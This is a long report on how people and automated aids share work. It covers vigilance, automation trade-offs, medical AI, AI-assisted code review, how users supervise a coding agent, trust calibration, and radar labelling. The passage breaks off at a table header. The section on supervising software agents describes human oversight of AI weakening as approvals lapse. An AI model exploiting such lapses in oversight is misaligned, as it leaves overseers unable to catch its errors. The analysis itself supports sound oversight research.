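Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews presented evidence in 2008 that people find watchkeeping mentally demanding and stressful even though they have little to do. Researchers had previously assumed that watchkeepers missed signals because the work was too undemanding to keep them alert. Because monitoring is demanding, the table above understates the operator's workload when volume stays the same. She works on referred tracks for 24 minutes of the hour, and if she spends the other 36 watching for a wrong label, she is working then too.

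People can also fail to act on danger directly in front of them. In an experiment at Volvo Cars, almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road, according to *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column republished in The Straits Times. Some may have seen the object and expected the car to stop, so inattention may not be the only cause.

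### Routine gains and losses at failure

If Bainbridge was right, more automation should improve performance while it works and make performance worse when it fails. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey tested this in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked the systems by how much each one automated, using the four stages introduced earlier.

With more automation, people generally performed better in routine conditions and had a lower workload. They also knew less about the situation and performed worse when the automation failed. These losses were largest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action.

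The boundary may lie at that point because an aid that only labels a track leaves the operator to decide what to do about it, so she has to think about where the track is heading and what else is nearby. If the aid also recommends firing, she can approve that without working any of this out. When the recommendations stop, she has no picture of her own of the situation to work from.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the aid fails and in which cases. In an invented example, a more automated system raises the share of correct decisions from 90% to 96% when it works, but lowers it from 70% to 40% when it fails. It is better on average if it fails in fewer than about 17% of cases. With failures in 1% of cases, the average is 95.4% correct with the more automated system and 89.8% with the less automated one. The average is a poor guide, though, if an enemy causes the failures.

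The finding may not apply everywhere, because much of the evidence comes from simplified laboratory tasks. In a 2020 paper in *Human Factors*, Jamieson and Skraaning reported looking for the same trade-off among professional operators in a nuclear power plant simulator and not finding it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment wasn't a proper test of the trade-off. Professionals in a control room can rely on colleagues, procedures and years of training, which could well protect them. For now, it seems reasonable for a navy to treat the trade-off as a risk and test for it on its own systems, without assuming that it will be as large as in the laboratory.

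### Colonoscopy and lost skill

Some of the most direct evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems can highlight possible growths on the video. A 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced such a system.

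When doctors performed colonoscopies without computer highlighting, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before they had started using the highlighting and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They may have grown used to the highlighting and searched less thoroughly without it.

The study was observational, so other explanations remain. It did not randomly assign patients to colonoscopies with or without AI, and the patients examined without it may have differed between the two periods. The centres also performed many more colonoscopies in the second period, so tired or hurried doctors could account for some of the fall. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. A change in habit seems more likely, and doctors might reverse that more quickly.

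This doesn't mean the AI did harm while it was on. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, because both have randomised trials. A hospital could find more growths overall with AI and still have a problem when the system is down. Airlines face a similar problem and encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally, as The Straits Times notes.

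### Reading mammograms

Breast screening, like Mackworth's clock, requires people to watch for a rare signal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. In many programmes two radiologists read every examination independently.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to this standard double reading or to reading supported by AI. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes. The radiologists could also use the AI's findings as they read.

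The first safety analysis, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, covered 80,033 participants. Radiologists detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Later results were stronger, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises them:

| Outcome | AI-supported reading compared with double reading |
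|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 against 5.0 |
| Reading workload | 44% lower |
| Cancers that appeared between screening rounds | 12% fewer, not a statistically significant reduction |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 6.7 percentage points higher |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% in both groups |

Cancers that appear between screening rounds matter because they include those that the radiologists missed. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was no worse on this measure, and it did. The higher detection rate also makes it unlikely that the radiologists had started clearing images without examining them properly.

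The way the trial divided the work probably helped. If each reading counts equally, a 44% cut means about 112 readings for every 100 women instead of 200, so a radiologist still looked at every examination but only roughly 12 women in 100 got a second reading. Unlike Bainbridge's process operator, the radiologists were not reduced to watching a machine do the work, and they kept practising on ordinary images as well as suspicious ones.

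The risk is that the AI scores a cancer below 10, because only one radiologist then reads the examination. In Norwegian screening data, the AI version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers detected at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. For cancers that radiologists had missed and that appeared between screening rounds, the figure was about 45% with both versions. An update can therefore change which examinations get a second reading without giving more of the missed cancers a score of 10.

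Hospitals can also add AI without taking any reading away from radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the examination went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. With this arrangement, radiologists get as much practice at reading as before and the AI can't influence their first judgement, but they save no time.

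*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* cautions that only one randomised trial, in one country and with one AI system, has shown an increase in cancers detected. MASAI's main results also don't show how well its radiologists would read without AI after several years of using it, the question the colonoscopy study raises.

### From writing code to reviewing it

Software development shows what can happen when output grows faster than people can check it. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues normally review before merging them into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from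 January 2024 to April 2026.

The company got its doubling after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the company's total volume more than tripled. The number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The company coped mostly by handing reviews to AI:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
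|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

These shares do not show how much the amounts changed. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. By the percentages above, the number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to about 65, so people were not neglecting their reviews. But the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

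An approval without comment may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, so He and colleagues can't tell how closely anyone read. But they found that pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging, and attracted about 9% more human comments, than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. When people did review AI-written code, they don't seem to have rushed it.

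Code quality did not obviously suffer. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and bug fixes didn't become unusually common after AI-written changes. But many problems may not show up in either measure, including security flaws and code that will be hard to maintain in three years. The share of pull requests merged also stayed roughly steady, but this is weak evidence of quality once reviewers have become more lenient or AI has replaced them.

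He and colleagues attribute only part of the increase in output to AI. Their preferred estimate compares developers with their coworkers in the same month and suggests that AI multiplied output per developer by about 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. Other firms might gain less, because this company paid for unlimited AI use and had many new projects. Not everyone shifted from writing code to reviewing it. Managers increased their pull requests by about 86% after adopting AI, more than any group of engineers, apparently because AI let them write code again.

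The evidence from open-source projects is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations and found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end of the period, which is a minimum because much AI use leaves no trace. People reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. A few prolific contributors may therefore account for most of the gap, and the typical developer's AI-assisted work may be reviewed as often as other work.

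Some companies give more of the checking to their most experienced staff. Amazon has reportedly required senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, according to a column in The Straits Times. Senior engineers are the most likely to spot a mistake, but there are fewer of them, and if juniors write less code themselves, it is hard to see where the next senior engineers will come from. The column also cites Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex automated system goes wrong. A reviewer who has twice as many pull requests to check in the same hours could easily end up taking the blame in this way.

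### Supervising software agents

A software agent can take many actions in a row, such as editing files and running programs, so its user has to decide how often to intervene. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time of the study, users had to approve each action by default, but they could let the agent act without their approval.

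New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among experienced users the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, with a median length of about 45 seconds.)

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions doesn't show that experienced users pay closer attention. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says, more modestly, that experienced users give the agent more freedom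 but don't intervene much more often. Users who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it before they became experienced.

People who approve a machine's every action may not be supervising it carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which promotes an automated alternative to manual approval, reports that paid testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

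People seem to supervise complex work less closely than simple work. Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. A long task has too many steps for anyone to approve each one, and experienced users may take on more of the complex tasks. Either way, the person sees less of the work where mistakes are harder to spot. (Anthropic used its own model to classify the tasks, so the categories are approximate.)

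The agent also decides when to ask for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Similarly, the aid that refers 20% of tracks to the radar operator saves her from looking at everything, provided that it correctly identifies the cases it can't handle. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments, and the figures don't count mistakes that neither the agent nor the user noticed.

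### How workload and trust affect each other

Low trust increases workload, because an operator who doubts an aid spends time checking it. In the earlier example, checking one settled track in four added 18 minutes of work an hour. Checking all 144 would add 72 minutes and double the operator's workload. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added work.

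High workload can also make an operator skip checks even when she doubts the labels. This may look like complacency to her commander, but telling her to be more sceptical won't give her more time. Skipping checks prevents her from learning whether the aid has improved or got worse, so her trust may still be based on the last time she checked.

In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) varied workload and the quality of advice in a simulated search for tornado survivors in Houston. In each of four 12-minute missions, 28 participants directed drones to find 20 survivors and bring them supplies. They had four drones in two missions and eight in the other two, where the search area was about twice as large. The system suggested flight paths, and every three minutes the suggestions switched between good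 ones and poor ones that might send a drone through smoke or out of the area. Nobody told the participants about the switches.

Participants found 91% of survivors with four drones and 83% with eight. They rated the eight-drone missions as somewhat more demanding, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Activity did not double with the number of drones. Multiplying the averages per drone gives about 34 interactions and 15 deliveries in a four-drone mission, and about 43 interactions and 16 deliveries in an eight-drone mission. Participants seem to have been close to the limit of what they could direct.

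Participants' trust in the suggestions and their responses to them didn't differ significantly with workload. They still had time to check, so this may not contradict the idea that busy people stop checking. They opened 81% of the sets of suggestions before deciding. When they responded without looking, they rejected 96 sets and accepted 23. Hartzler and colleagues think the workload was too low for a sensitive test, and expect that a continuous overload would force people to accept suggestions even when they didn't trust them. The larger search area also made survivors harder to find, so workload alone doesn't explain the drop from 91% to 83%.

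The quality of the advice did affect trust. During the first three minutes, participants rated their trust at 2.98 out of 5 if the suggestions were good and 2.66 if they were poor. After a poor start, they rejected more good suggestions over the whole mission (2.68 on average, against 2.05 after a good start). A bad first impression could therefore leave an operator doing work that the aid would have done well.

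An overloaded operator who accepts every label may trust the aid too much, or she may lack the time to check. Giving her fewer tracks for a while could show which. If she then starts to check the labels, the problem was her workload, but if she still accepts them all without looking, it is probably her trust.

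## When does a team decide better than its best member?

A person and an aid decide better together than either does alone when each has information the other lacks and someone can tell which one to rely on. Researchers call this complementarity, and it is probably rarer than most buyers of an aid expect. In experiments, people with an aid usually do better than people without one, but on average they do worse than the person or the aid alone, whichever is better.

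Four conditions have to hold for a team to decide better than its best member. First, the radar operator and her aid need different information. For example, the aid compares pulses with the whole emitter library, while she may have heard on the radio that an airliner is off course. Second, they have to make different errors, because if both mistake the same business jet for a patrol aircraft, neither can correct the other. Third, someone has to be able to tell which of them is more likely to be right about a given track. Fourth, the benefit of combining their judgements has to be worth the extra time and effort. If advice prevents two errors in every 100 tracks but adds 30 seconds to each track, the operator spends an extra 25 minutes for every error she avoids.

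Judging who is more likely to be right seems the hardest of these, and the confidence scores hardly helped in Gor and colleagues' quiz tournaments.

### How much a second opinion can add

Signal detection theory gives an upper limit on what two equally good members can achieve. Suppose the operator and the aid each score every track for how hostile it looks. Each member's scores average 0 for harmless tracks and d′ for hostile ones, with random noise of standard deviation 1. The correlation between the two members' noise is ρ, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if their errors are identical.

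If someone averages the two scores, the gap between hostile and harmless tracks is still d′. But some of the noise cancels out, and its variance falls from 1 to (1 + 1 + 2ρ) ÷ 4, or (1 + ρ) ÷ 2. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the noise gives:

team d′ = d′ ÷ √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2) = d′ × √(2 ÷ (1 + ρ))

For two members who each have a d′ of 1.5, this gives:

| Correlation of their noise (ρ) | Best possible team d′ | Tracks judged correctly, if half are hostile |
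|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.12 | 86% |
| 0.25 | 1.90 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 81% |
| 0.75 | 1.60 | 79% |
| 1 | 1.50 | 77% |

A correlation of 0.5 removes more than half of the possible gain in d′. An aid that uses the same radar picture as the operator and was trained on labels from people like her could easily have a correlation that high.

The formula holds only if the noise follows bell curves of the same width for hostile and harmless tracks, the correlation is the same for both kinds of track, and the members are equally sensitive. The members also have to share their full scores. If each only says "hostile" or "harmless", and both set their thresholds midway between the two averages, the team is right on 77% of tracks, the same as either member alone. The team has a choice to make only when they disagree, and then each is equally likely to be right.

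When members are unequal, a simple average of their scores can perform worse than the best member alone. If the operator has a d′ of 1.5, the aid has a d′ of 1.0 and ρ is 0.5, averaging gives a d′ of 1.44. The best weighting counts the operator's score four times as heavily as the aid's and raises d′ only to 1.53. She would hardly notice the improvement, and she would lose all of it if she gave the aid's score 60% of the weight of her own.

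### An alarm followed by a person

In many systems, an alarm monitors continuously and a person checks only when it sounds, so they don't both judge every case. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) analysed this arrangement for factories, flight decks and power-plant control rooms. It treated the alarm and the person as two noisy channels with partly correlated noise and calculated how well the two together would detect problems.

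Designers usually set an alarm's threshold to give the alarm itself the best combination of hits and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that a different threshold is better for the alarm and the person together. The person can reject a false alarm but never looks at a threat the alarm missed, so an alarm that someone checks should often be more sensitive than one working alone, provided that the person has time to check.

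The alarm from the first signal detection example can illustrate this. It has a d′ of 2 and watches 1,000 tracks, of which 10 are hostile. Suppose that when the operator reviews an alert, she confirms 90% of the real threats and mistakenly confirms 2% of the false alarms, and that her errors are unrelated to the alarm's. The table counts a missed threat and a false alarm as one error each:

| Alarm threshold | Alerts | Errors by the alarm alone | Errors if she reviews every alert | Errors if she has time for only 50 alerts |
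|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 315 | 306 | 7.7 | 9.6 |
| 1.0 | 165 | 159 | 5.6 | 8.7 |
| 2.5 | 9 | 13 | 7.3 | 7.3 |

Of these three settings, the strictest is best when the alarm works alone. When an operator can review every alert, the middle setting is best, although it performs terribly when the alarm is tested alone. If she has time to review at most 50 alerts, the strictest setting is best again.

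Sorkin and Woods likewise found that overall performance depended heavily on how the person monitored the system, and that adjusting the alarm to that person's workload could bring large gains. A navy that buys the alarm with the best test score can't know which setting to use unless it also tests the alarm with operators at their usual workload.

### Teams in experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. The results are in Hedges' g, a difference in standard deviations with a correction for small samples:

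| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – creating something, such as text or an image | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

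Aids therefore helped people, but in the average experiment the stronger member would have done better alone than the team did. The difference between decision and creation tasks was statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks was not, because it was based on only 34 results.

Whether the person or the AI was stronger alone mattered more. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss tests of different tasks that used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying images of birds. On the reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the team 69%. On the birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the team 90%. If the members' errors were unrelated, at least one of them would have been right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. The bird team came close to that limit, but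 the review team often chose the wrong answer when one member had the right one.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This seems likely, because a person who can't recognise a fake review also can't tell when the AI has misclassified one. It is discouraging for buyers, who usually want help with work that people do badly.

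In more than 95% of the systems in the analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results provide little evidence about other ways of dividing the work. The analysis also leaves out tasks that one member can't do without the other. It slightly underestimates teams relative to their best member, because whichever member scored higher in a given experiment may have been lucky. The results varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor prediction for any particular team.

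Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, which produces text or images. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, teams beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of those results came with a test of the AI alone, which is needed to check whether the person added anything. In these, the teams fell short of the better member by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments.

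Teams in the new analysis did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this is only an association, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. They checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process, so the exact figures are less certain than those from 2024, though only a great many extraction errors would reverse the main result.

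Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that these experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. A typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only ten papers included any condition with such feedback. Teams that got feedback did slightly better than their best member (g = 0.12) and teams without it did slightly worse (−0.17), but either effect could plausibly be zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers.

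The objection is reasonable and fits the quiz teams, who got much better at choosing between AIs as they saw results. But no study in the set compared the same task with and without feedback, so something else about those ten papers may explain the difference. Feedback would also be of limited help to a radar operator who rarely finds out what a track was.

### Radiologists and overlapping evidence

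Experts can fail to gain from an aid even when they have information that it lacks. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists and the records of 324 past patients. For each case, the radiologists saw a chest X-ray, either alone or with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history or both. The AI was trained on about 220,000 X-rays and was not given the clinical history.

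The radiologists estimated the probability that each abnormality was present. Because many chest conditions have no definitive test, the researchers compared these estimates with the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists. The main analysis covers two broad categories: abnormalities of the heart and central chest, and cloudy areas in the lungs.

The AI had an AUC of 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists. AUC measures accuracy in ranking cases, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. A statistical formula that combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's own judgement scored 0.88. If the scores follow bell curves, d′ rose from about 1.47 to 1.66, so combining the two offered a real but modest gain.

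Clinical history brought the radiologists' answers 4% closer to the specialists', but the AI's predictions made no significant difference on average. The radiologists' probabilities did move about 18% closer to the AI's predictions, but the benefits and harms cancelled out. The AI helped when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, or when the radiologist was unsure. It did harm when it was unsure, or when the radiologist had been confident, and usually right, that nothing was there.

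Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, and they treated the two as independent even though both came largely from the same X-ray.

Suppose a doctor sees a shadow on an X-ray and puts the odds of pneumonia at 3 to 1, or 75%. The AI's result is based on the same shadow and would multiply the odds by 4 if it were new evidence. If the AI has picked up nothing else, she should stay at 75%. If she treats its result as independent, she ends at 12 to 1, or 92%, because she has counted the shadow twice. If she also gives the result half the weight it would deserve as new evidence, she multiplies the odds by 2 (the square root of 4) and ends at 6 to 1, or 86%. Her distrust of the AI partly offsets the double-counting.

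Agarwal and colleagues prove that giving the AI too little weight can't by itself make a doctor's decisions worse than they were without it, because she still revises her judgment in the right direction, just not far enough. Her decisions can get worse if she treats evidence she shares with the AI as independent, because she may revise her judgment when she should have left it unchanged. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found that participants gave the AI too little weight.

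The experiment is limited because its AI dates from 2019, the radiologists read past cases, and it measured accuracy by agreement with specialists, who could be wrong. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference, which suggests that the radiologists were already trying to be accurate.

They also had little time to get used to this particular AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI reported, and by the second year they rejected 12%. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, but the number of scans per radiologist also nearly doubled, so some may have accepted more of its findings because they were busy. Patient mortality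 did not change, which rules out a disaster, but mortality is too coarse a measure to show whether diagnosis got better or worse. The figures also can't show complementarity, because they don't include a comparison with the AI alone.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out when double-counting shared evidence, which they call correlation neglect, harms a team's decisions more than the AI's help improves them. In their model, a question has two possible answers, equally likely beforehand, and the evidence consists of many separate cues with normally distributed noise. The person and the AI each have some of the cues, and the overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. The AI reports the full strength of its evidence, and the person weights it and adds it to her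 own.

They prove that a person who weighs everything correctly never does worse than either member alone. With two equally capable members, her sensitivity follows the formula above, with the overlap in place of ρ. Any loss must therefore come from how she combines the evidence. For a person who ignores the overlap completely but otherwise gives the AI full weight, their results can be converted into d′. If she has a d′ of 1.5 alone, this is how good the AI has to be for each arrangement to win:

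| Overlap | Person alone is best | Team is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Never | AI's d′ below 1.91 | Above 1.91 |
| 75% | Below 1.06 | 1.06 to 1.65 | Above 1.65 |
| 90% | Below 1.34 | 1.34 to 1.55 | Above 1.55 |

As the overlap grows, the range in which the team decides better than its best member shrinks towards the point where both members are equally good. At that point, double-counting makes her overconfident but doesn't change her answer, because equal weights are correct.

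Improving a weak AI can therefore make the team worse at first, because the person has more duplicated evidence to count twice, but the loss is small. At 90% overlap, a person with a d′ of 1.5 never loses more than about one percentage point of accuracy this way.

A person who gives the AI less weight than its reliability warrants is harmed less by a weak, redundant AI, but also benefits less from a strong one. The best level of trust therefore depends on how much the AI's information overlaps with what the person already knows, as well as on how reliable the AI is. Lee and See's definition of calibrated trust doesn't account for the operator's knowledge, so it can't fully determine how much a team should rely on the AI.

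Kong and colleagues tested the model on data from 315 online workers who answered multiple-choice questions before and after seeing an AI's response. The workers got 61% right alone and 82% with help. With GPT-4o, the stronger of the two AIs, teams got 85.1% right, while the AI alone got 88.4%. With a small Llama model, the team and the AI were about equal. Workers gave the AI's answers about a quarter of the optimal weight. But the estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, so the data barely test the model's predictions about double-counting. The results fit the simpler explanation that people lose accuracy by overruling a better adviser.

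### Calibrated members and an uncalibrated team

A team of two well-calibrated members is not necessarily well calibrated. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) assume that a person and a model each sort cases into groups and are right, on average, about the probabilities in every group. They then examine what happens to this knowledge when a formula combines the two sets of predictions.

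They prove that the two formulas they study can keep the model's calibration but, under fairly general conditions, lose the person's. The model reports a probability, while the person reports only an answer. Suppose the operator is right 90% of the time when she calls a fast, low track hostile and 60% of the time when she calls a slow one hostile. Either formula receives only the word "hostile" in both cases, so it has to treat them alike unless the model can distinguish the two kinds of track.

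One of the formulas also assumes that the members' errors are independent, so it double-counts shared evidence, much as Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists did. On nearly 29,000 human classifications of everyday images, where people and model saw the same thing, the best-calibrated model never produced the best combination. On images of skin lesions, better calibration did improve the combination when a simulated person knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. Because the person was simulated, this result checks the mathematics but doesn't show how doctors behave.

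Nalisnick and colleagues also cite a proof by Peng and colleagues that no fixed, non-trivial rule for combining calibrated confidences can guarantee that a team does at least as well as its worse member. This is compatible with Kong and colleagues' proof, because their ideal decision-maker knows exactly how much the evidence overlaps, and a team that doesn't know this has no such guarantee.

### Advice or routing

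An organisation can leave all the decisions to the machine, leave them all to people, give people the machine's advice, or assign each case to either a person or the machine.

| Arrangement | When it should win |
|---|---|
| Machine alone | The aid is clearly better on every kind of case, and the person has little information that it lacks |
| Human alone | The aid is weak and mostly repeats what the person can already see |
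| Advice | Both have different evidence about the same case, and the person can weigh it |
| Routing | Each is better on certain kinds of case, and someone can recognise these in advance |

Suppose that 80% of tracks are over open sea and 20% are in a civil airway. The aid is better over the sea and the operator is better in the airway. With advice, she accepts some of the aid's errors and overrules some of its right answers:

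| | Right over open sea | Right in the airway | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid alone | 95% | 60% | 88% |
| Operator alone | 85% | 90% | 86% |
| Operator with advice | 92% | 82% | 90% |
| Routing | 95% | 90% | 94% |

Routing also leaves her with only a fifth of the tracks. It would still beat advice here even if it sent a quarter of each kind of track to the wrong member. But it uses only one member's judgement on each track, so its accuracy can't exceed 94%. If the two members' errors were unrelated, at least one member would be right on about 99% of tracks, and an operator who always knew which one to believe could reach that accuracy with advice. If both members were equally good on every kind of track, routing wouldn't improve accuracy, but combining their scores could still raise a d′ of 1.5 to as much as 2.12.

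Agarwal and colleagues used their data to calculate the best way to handle each patient's case, weighing errors against the cost of a radiologist's time. A computer would assign each case using only the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined evidence correctly, it would be best to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give the rest to a radiologist with the AI's advice. The radiologists in the study did not, so it was best to give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who did not see its prediction. These results are calculated from experimental data, and nobody has tested the arrangement in a trial. Few experiments have tested dividing the work directly. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, and their average gain was small and could have been chance.

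A router must also be able to separate the cases where the person does better from those where the model does. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that it can't minimise errors otherwise. If the person has information that the router lacks, it can use only her average performance. The operator who has heard about the off-course airliner might be certain what a track over open sea is, but the router would still send it to the aid, because the aid usually does better there. She could be allowed to claim such tracks, but she would then have to watch every track to find them.

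Routing is even riskier against an enemy, because no person will look at a false signal that resembles the tracks the aid normally handles best.

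## How do radar and electronic-warfare operators share work with machines?

Machines do nearly all the early work, because radar pulses arrive too fast for a person to examine. People prepare the machines before a mission, decide what to do about the results, and afterwards work out what the unfamiliar signals were. By the time a radar operator sees the label "hostile", software has made several judgements that she can't easily check.

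Her label comes from electronic warfare, the military use of the electromagnetic spectrum to sense, disrupt or protect signals such as radar and radio. A ship's radar transmits pulses and measures the echoes to find where an object is and how fast it is moving. A separate receiver transmits nothing and picks up pulses from other radars. Pulses from an approaching aircraft may reveal what kind of radar it carries, and therefore what kind of aircraft it is.

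### From pulse to label

The receiver registers a pulse when the energy at some frequency rises above a threshold, and then measures the pulse. *Physics-guided deep metric learning with continuous time embeddings* (Agnihotri and Kaur, 2026) lists the five standard measurements: arrival time, frequency, length, direction and strength. Where there are many transmitters, a receiver may have to handle tens of millions of pulses a second, according to *AI for Electromagnetic Warfare*, a white paper by Courtat, Deveraux and colleagues from the defence company Thales.

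Pulses from different radars arrive mixed together, so software has to sort them by source, using direction, frequency and timing. Suppose pulses arrive at 0, 200, 900, 1,000, 1,600, 2,000, 2,300 and 3,000 microseconds. Gaps of 700 and 1,000 microseconds recur because one radar is transmitting every 1,000 microseconds, starting at 0, and another every 700, starting at 200. The software also has to ignore the gap of 1,400, which recurs only because it is twice 700. At 3,000 microseconds both radars' pulses arrive together, and the receiver may record them as one pulse with the wrong strength.

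The software then summarises each group of pulses as a description of one transmitter and looks for it in the emitter library. The library stores ranges of values, and the ranges can overlap. In this invented example, the received signal fits two entries:

| | Frequency (MHz) | Gap between pulses (microseconds) | Pulse length (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received signal | 9,352 | 1,000 | 2.0 |
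| Library entry: airliner's weather radar | 9,330–9,370 | 700–2,500 | 1–20 |
| Library entry: enemy fighter's search radar | 9,200–9,600 | 600–1,100 | 1.5–2.5 |

The software needs a rule for choosing between candidate radars. It can name the closest match, the radar that is most common in the area or the most dangerous one. The watchstander on the aircraft carrier off Virginia did not know that the software there named the most dangerous one. If the display shows both candidates, the operator can check which one better fits the aircraft's height, speed and route, but if it shows only "hostile", she doesn't know there was another candidate.

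Next, the software ranks the transmitters by how dangerous they seem, using rules people wrote beforehand. A radar continuously tracking the ship usually ranks above one searching the sky, because an attacker may track the ship this way just before firing. The operator sees the ranking, and she and her commander decide whether to call the aircraft by radio, jam its radar, launch decoys or fire.

Radar and electronic-warfare operators may have very little time. A missile that travels 300 metres a second and comes into view 20 kilometres away arrives in 67 seconds. If the operator spends 30 seconds checking the label, she has less than 40 left for everything else. Some air-defence systems therefore have an automatic mode, in which they respond to a threat by themselves while a person supervises and can abort the attack (Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris, 2025, *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming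 With Robotic Wingmen*).

In a lecture in June 2026, Haigh (2026), in *Cognitive RF Systems*, gave time scales of seconds or less for sensing and responding to signals, and minutes to days for planning and coordination. The times below are rough, and they vary between systems:

| Step | Who does it | Time | What the operator can still check |
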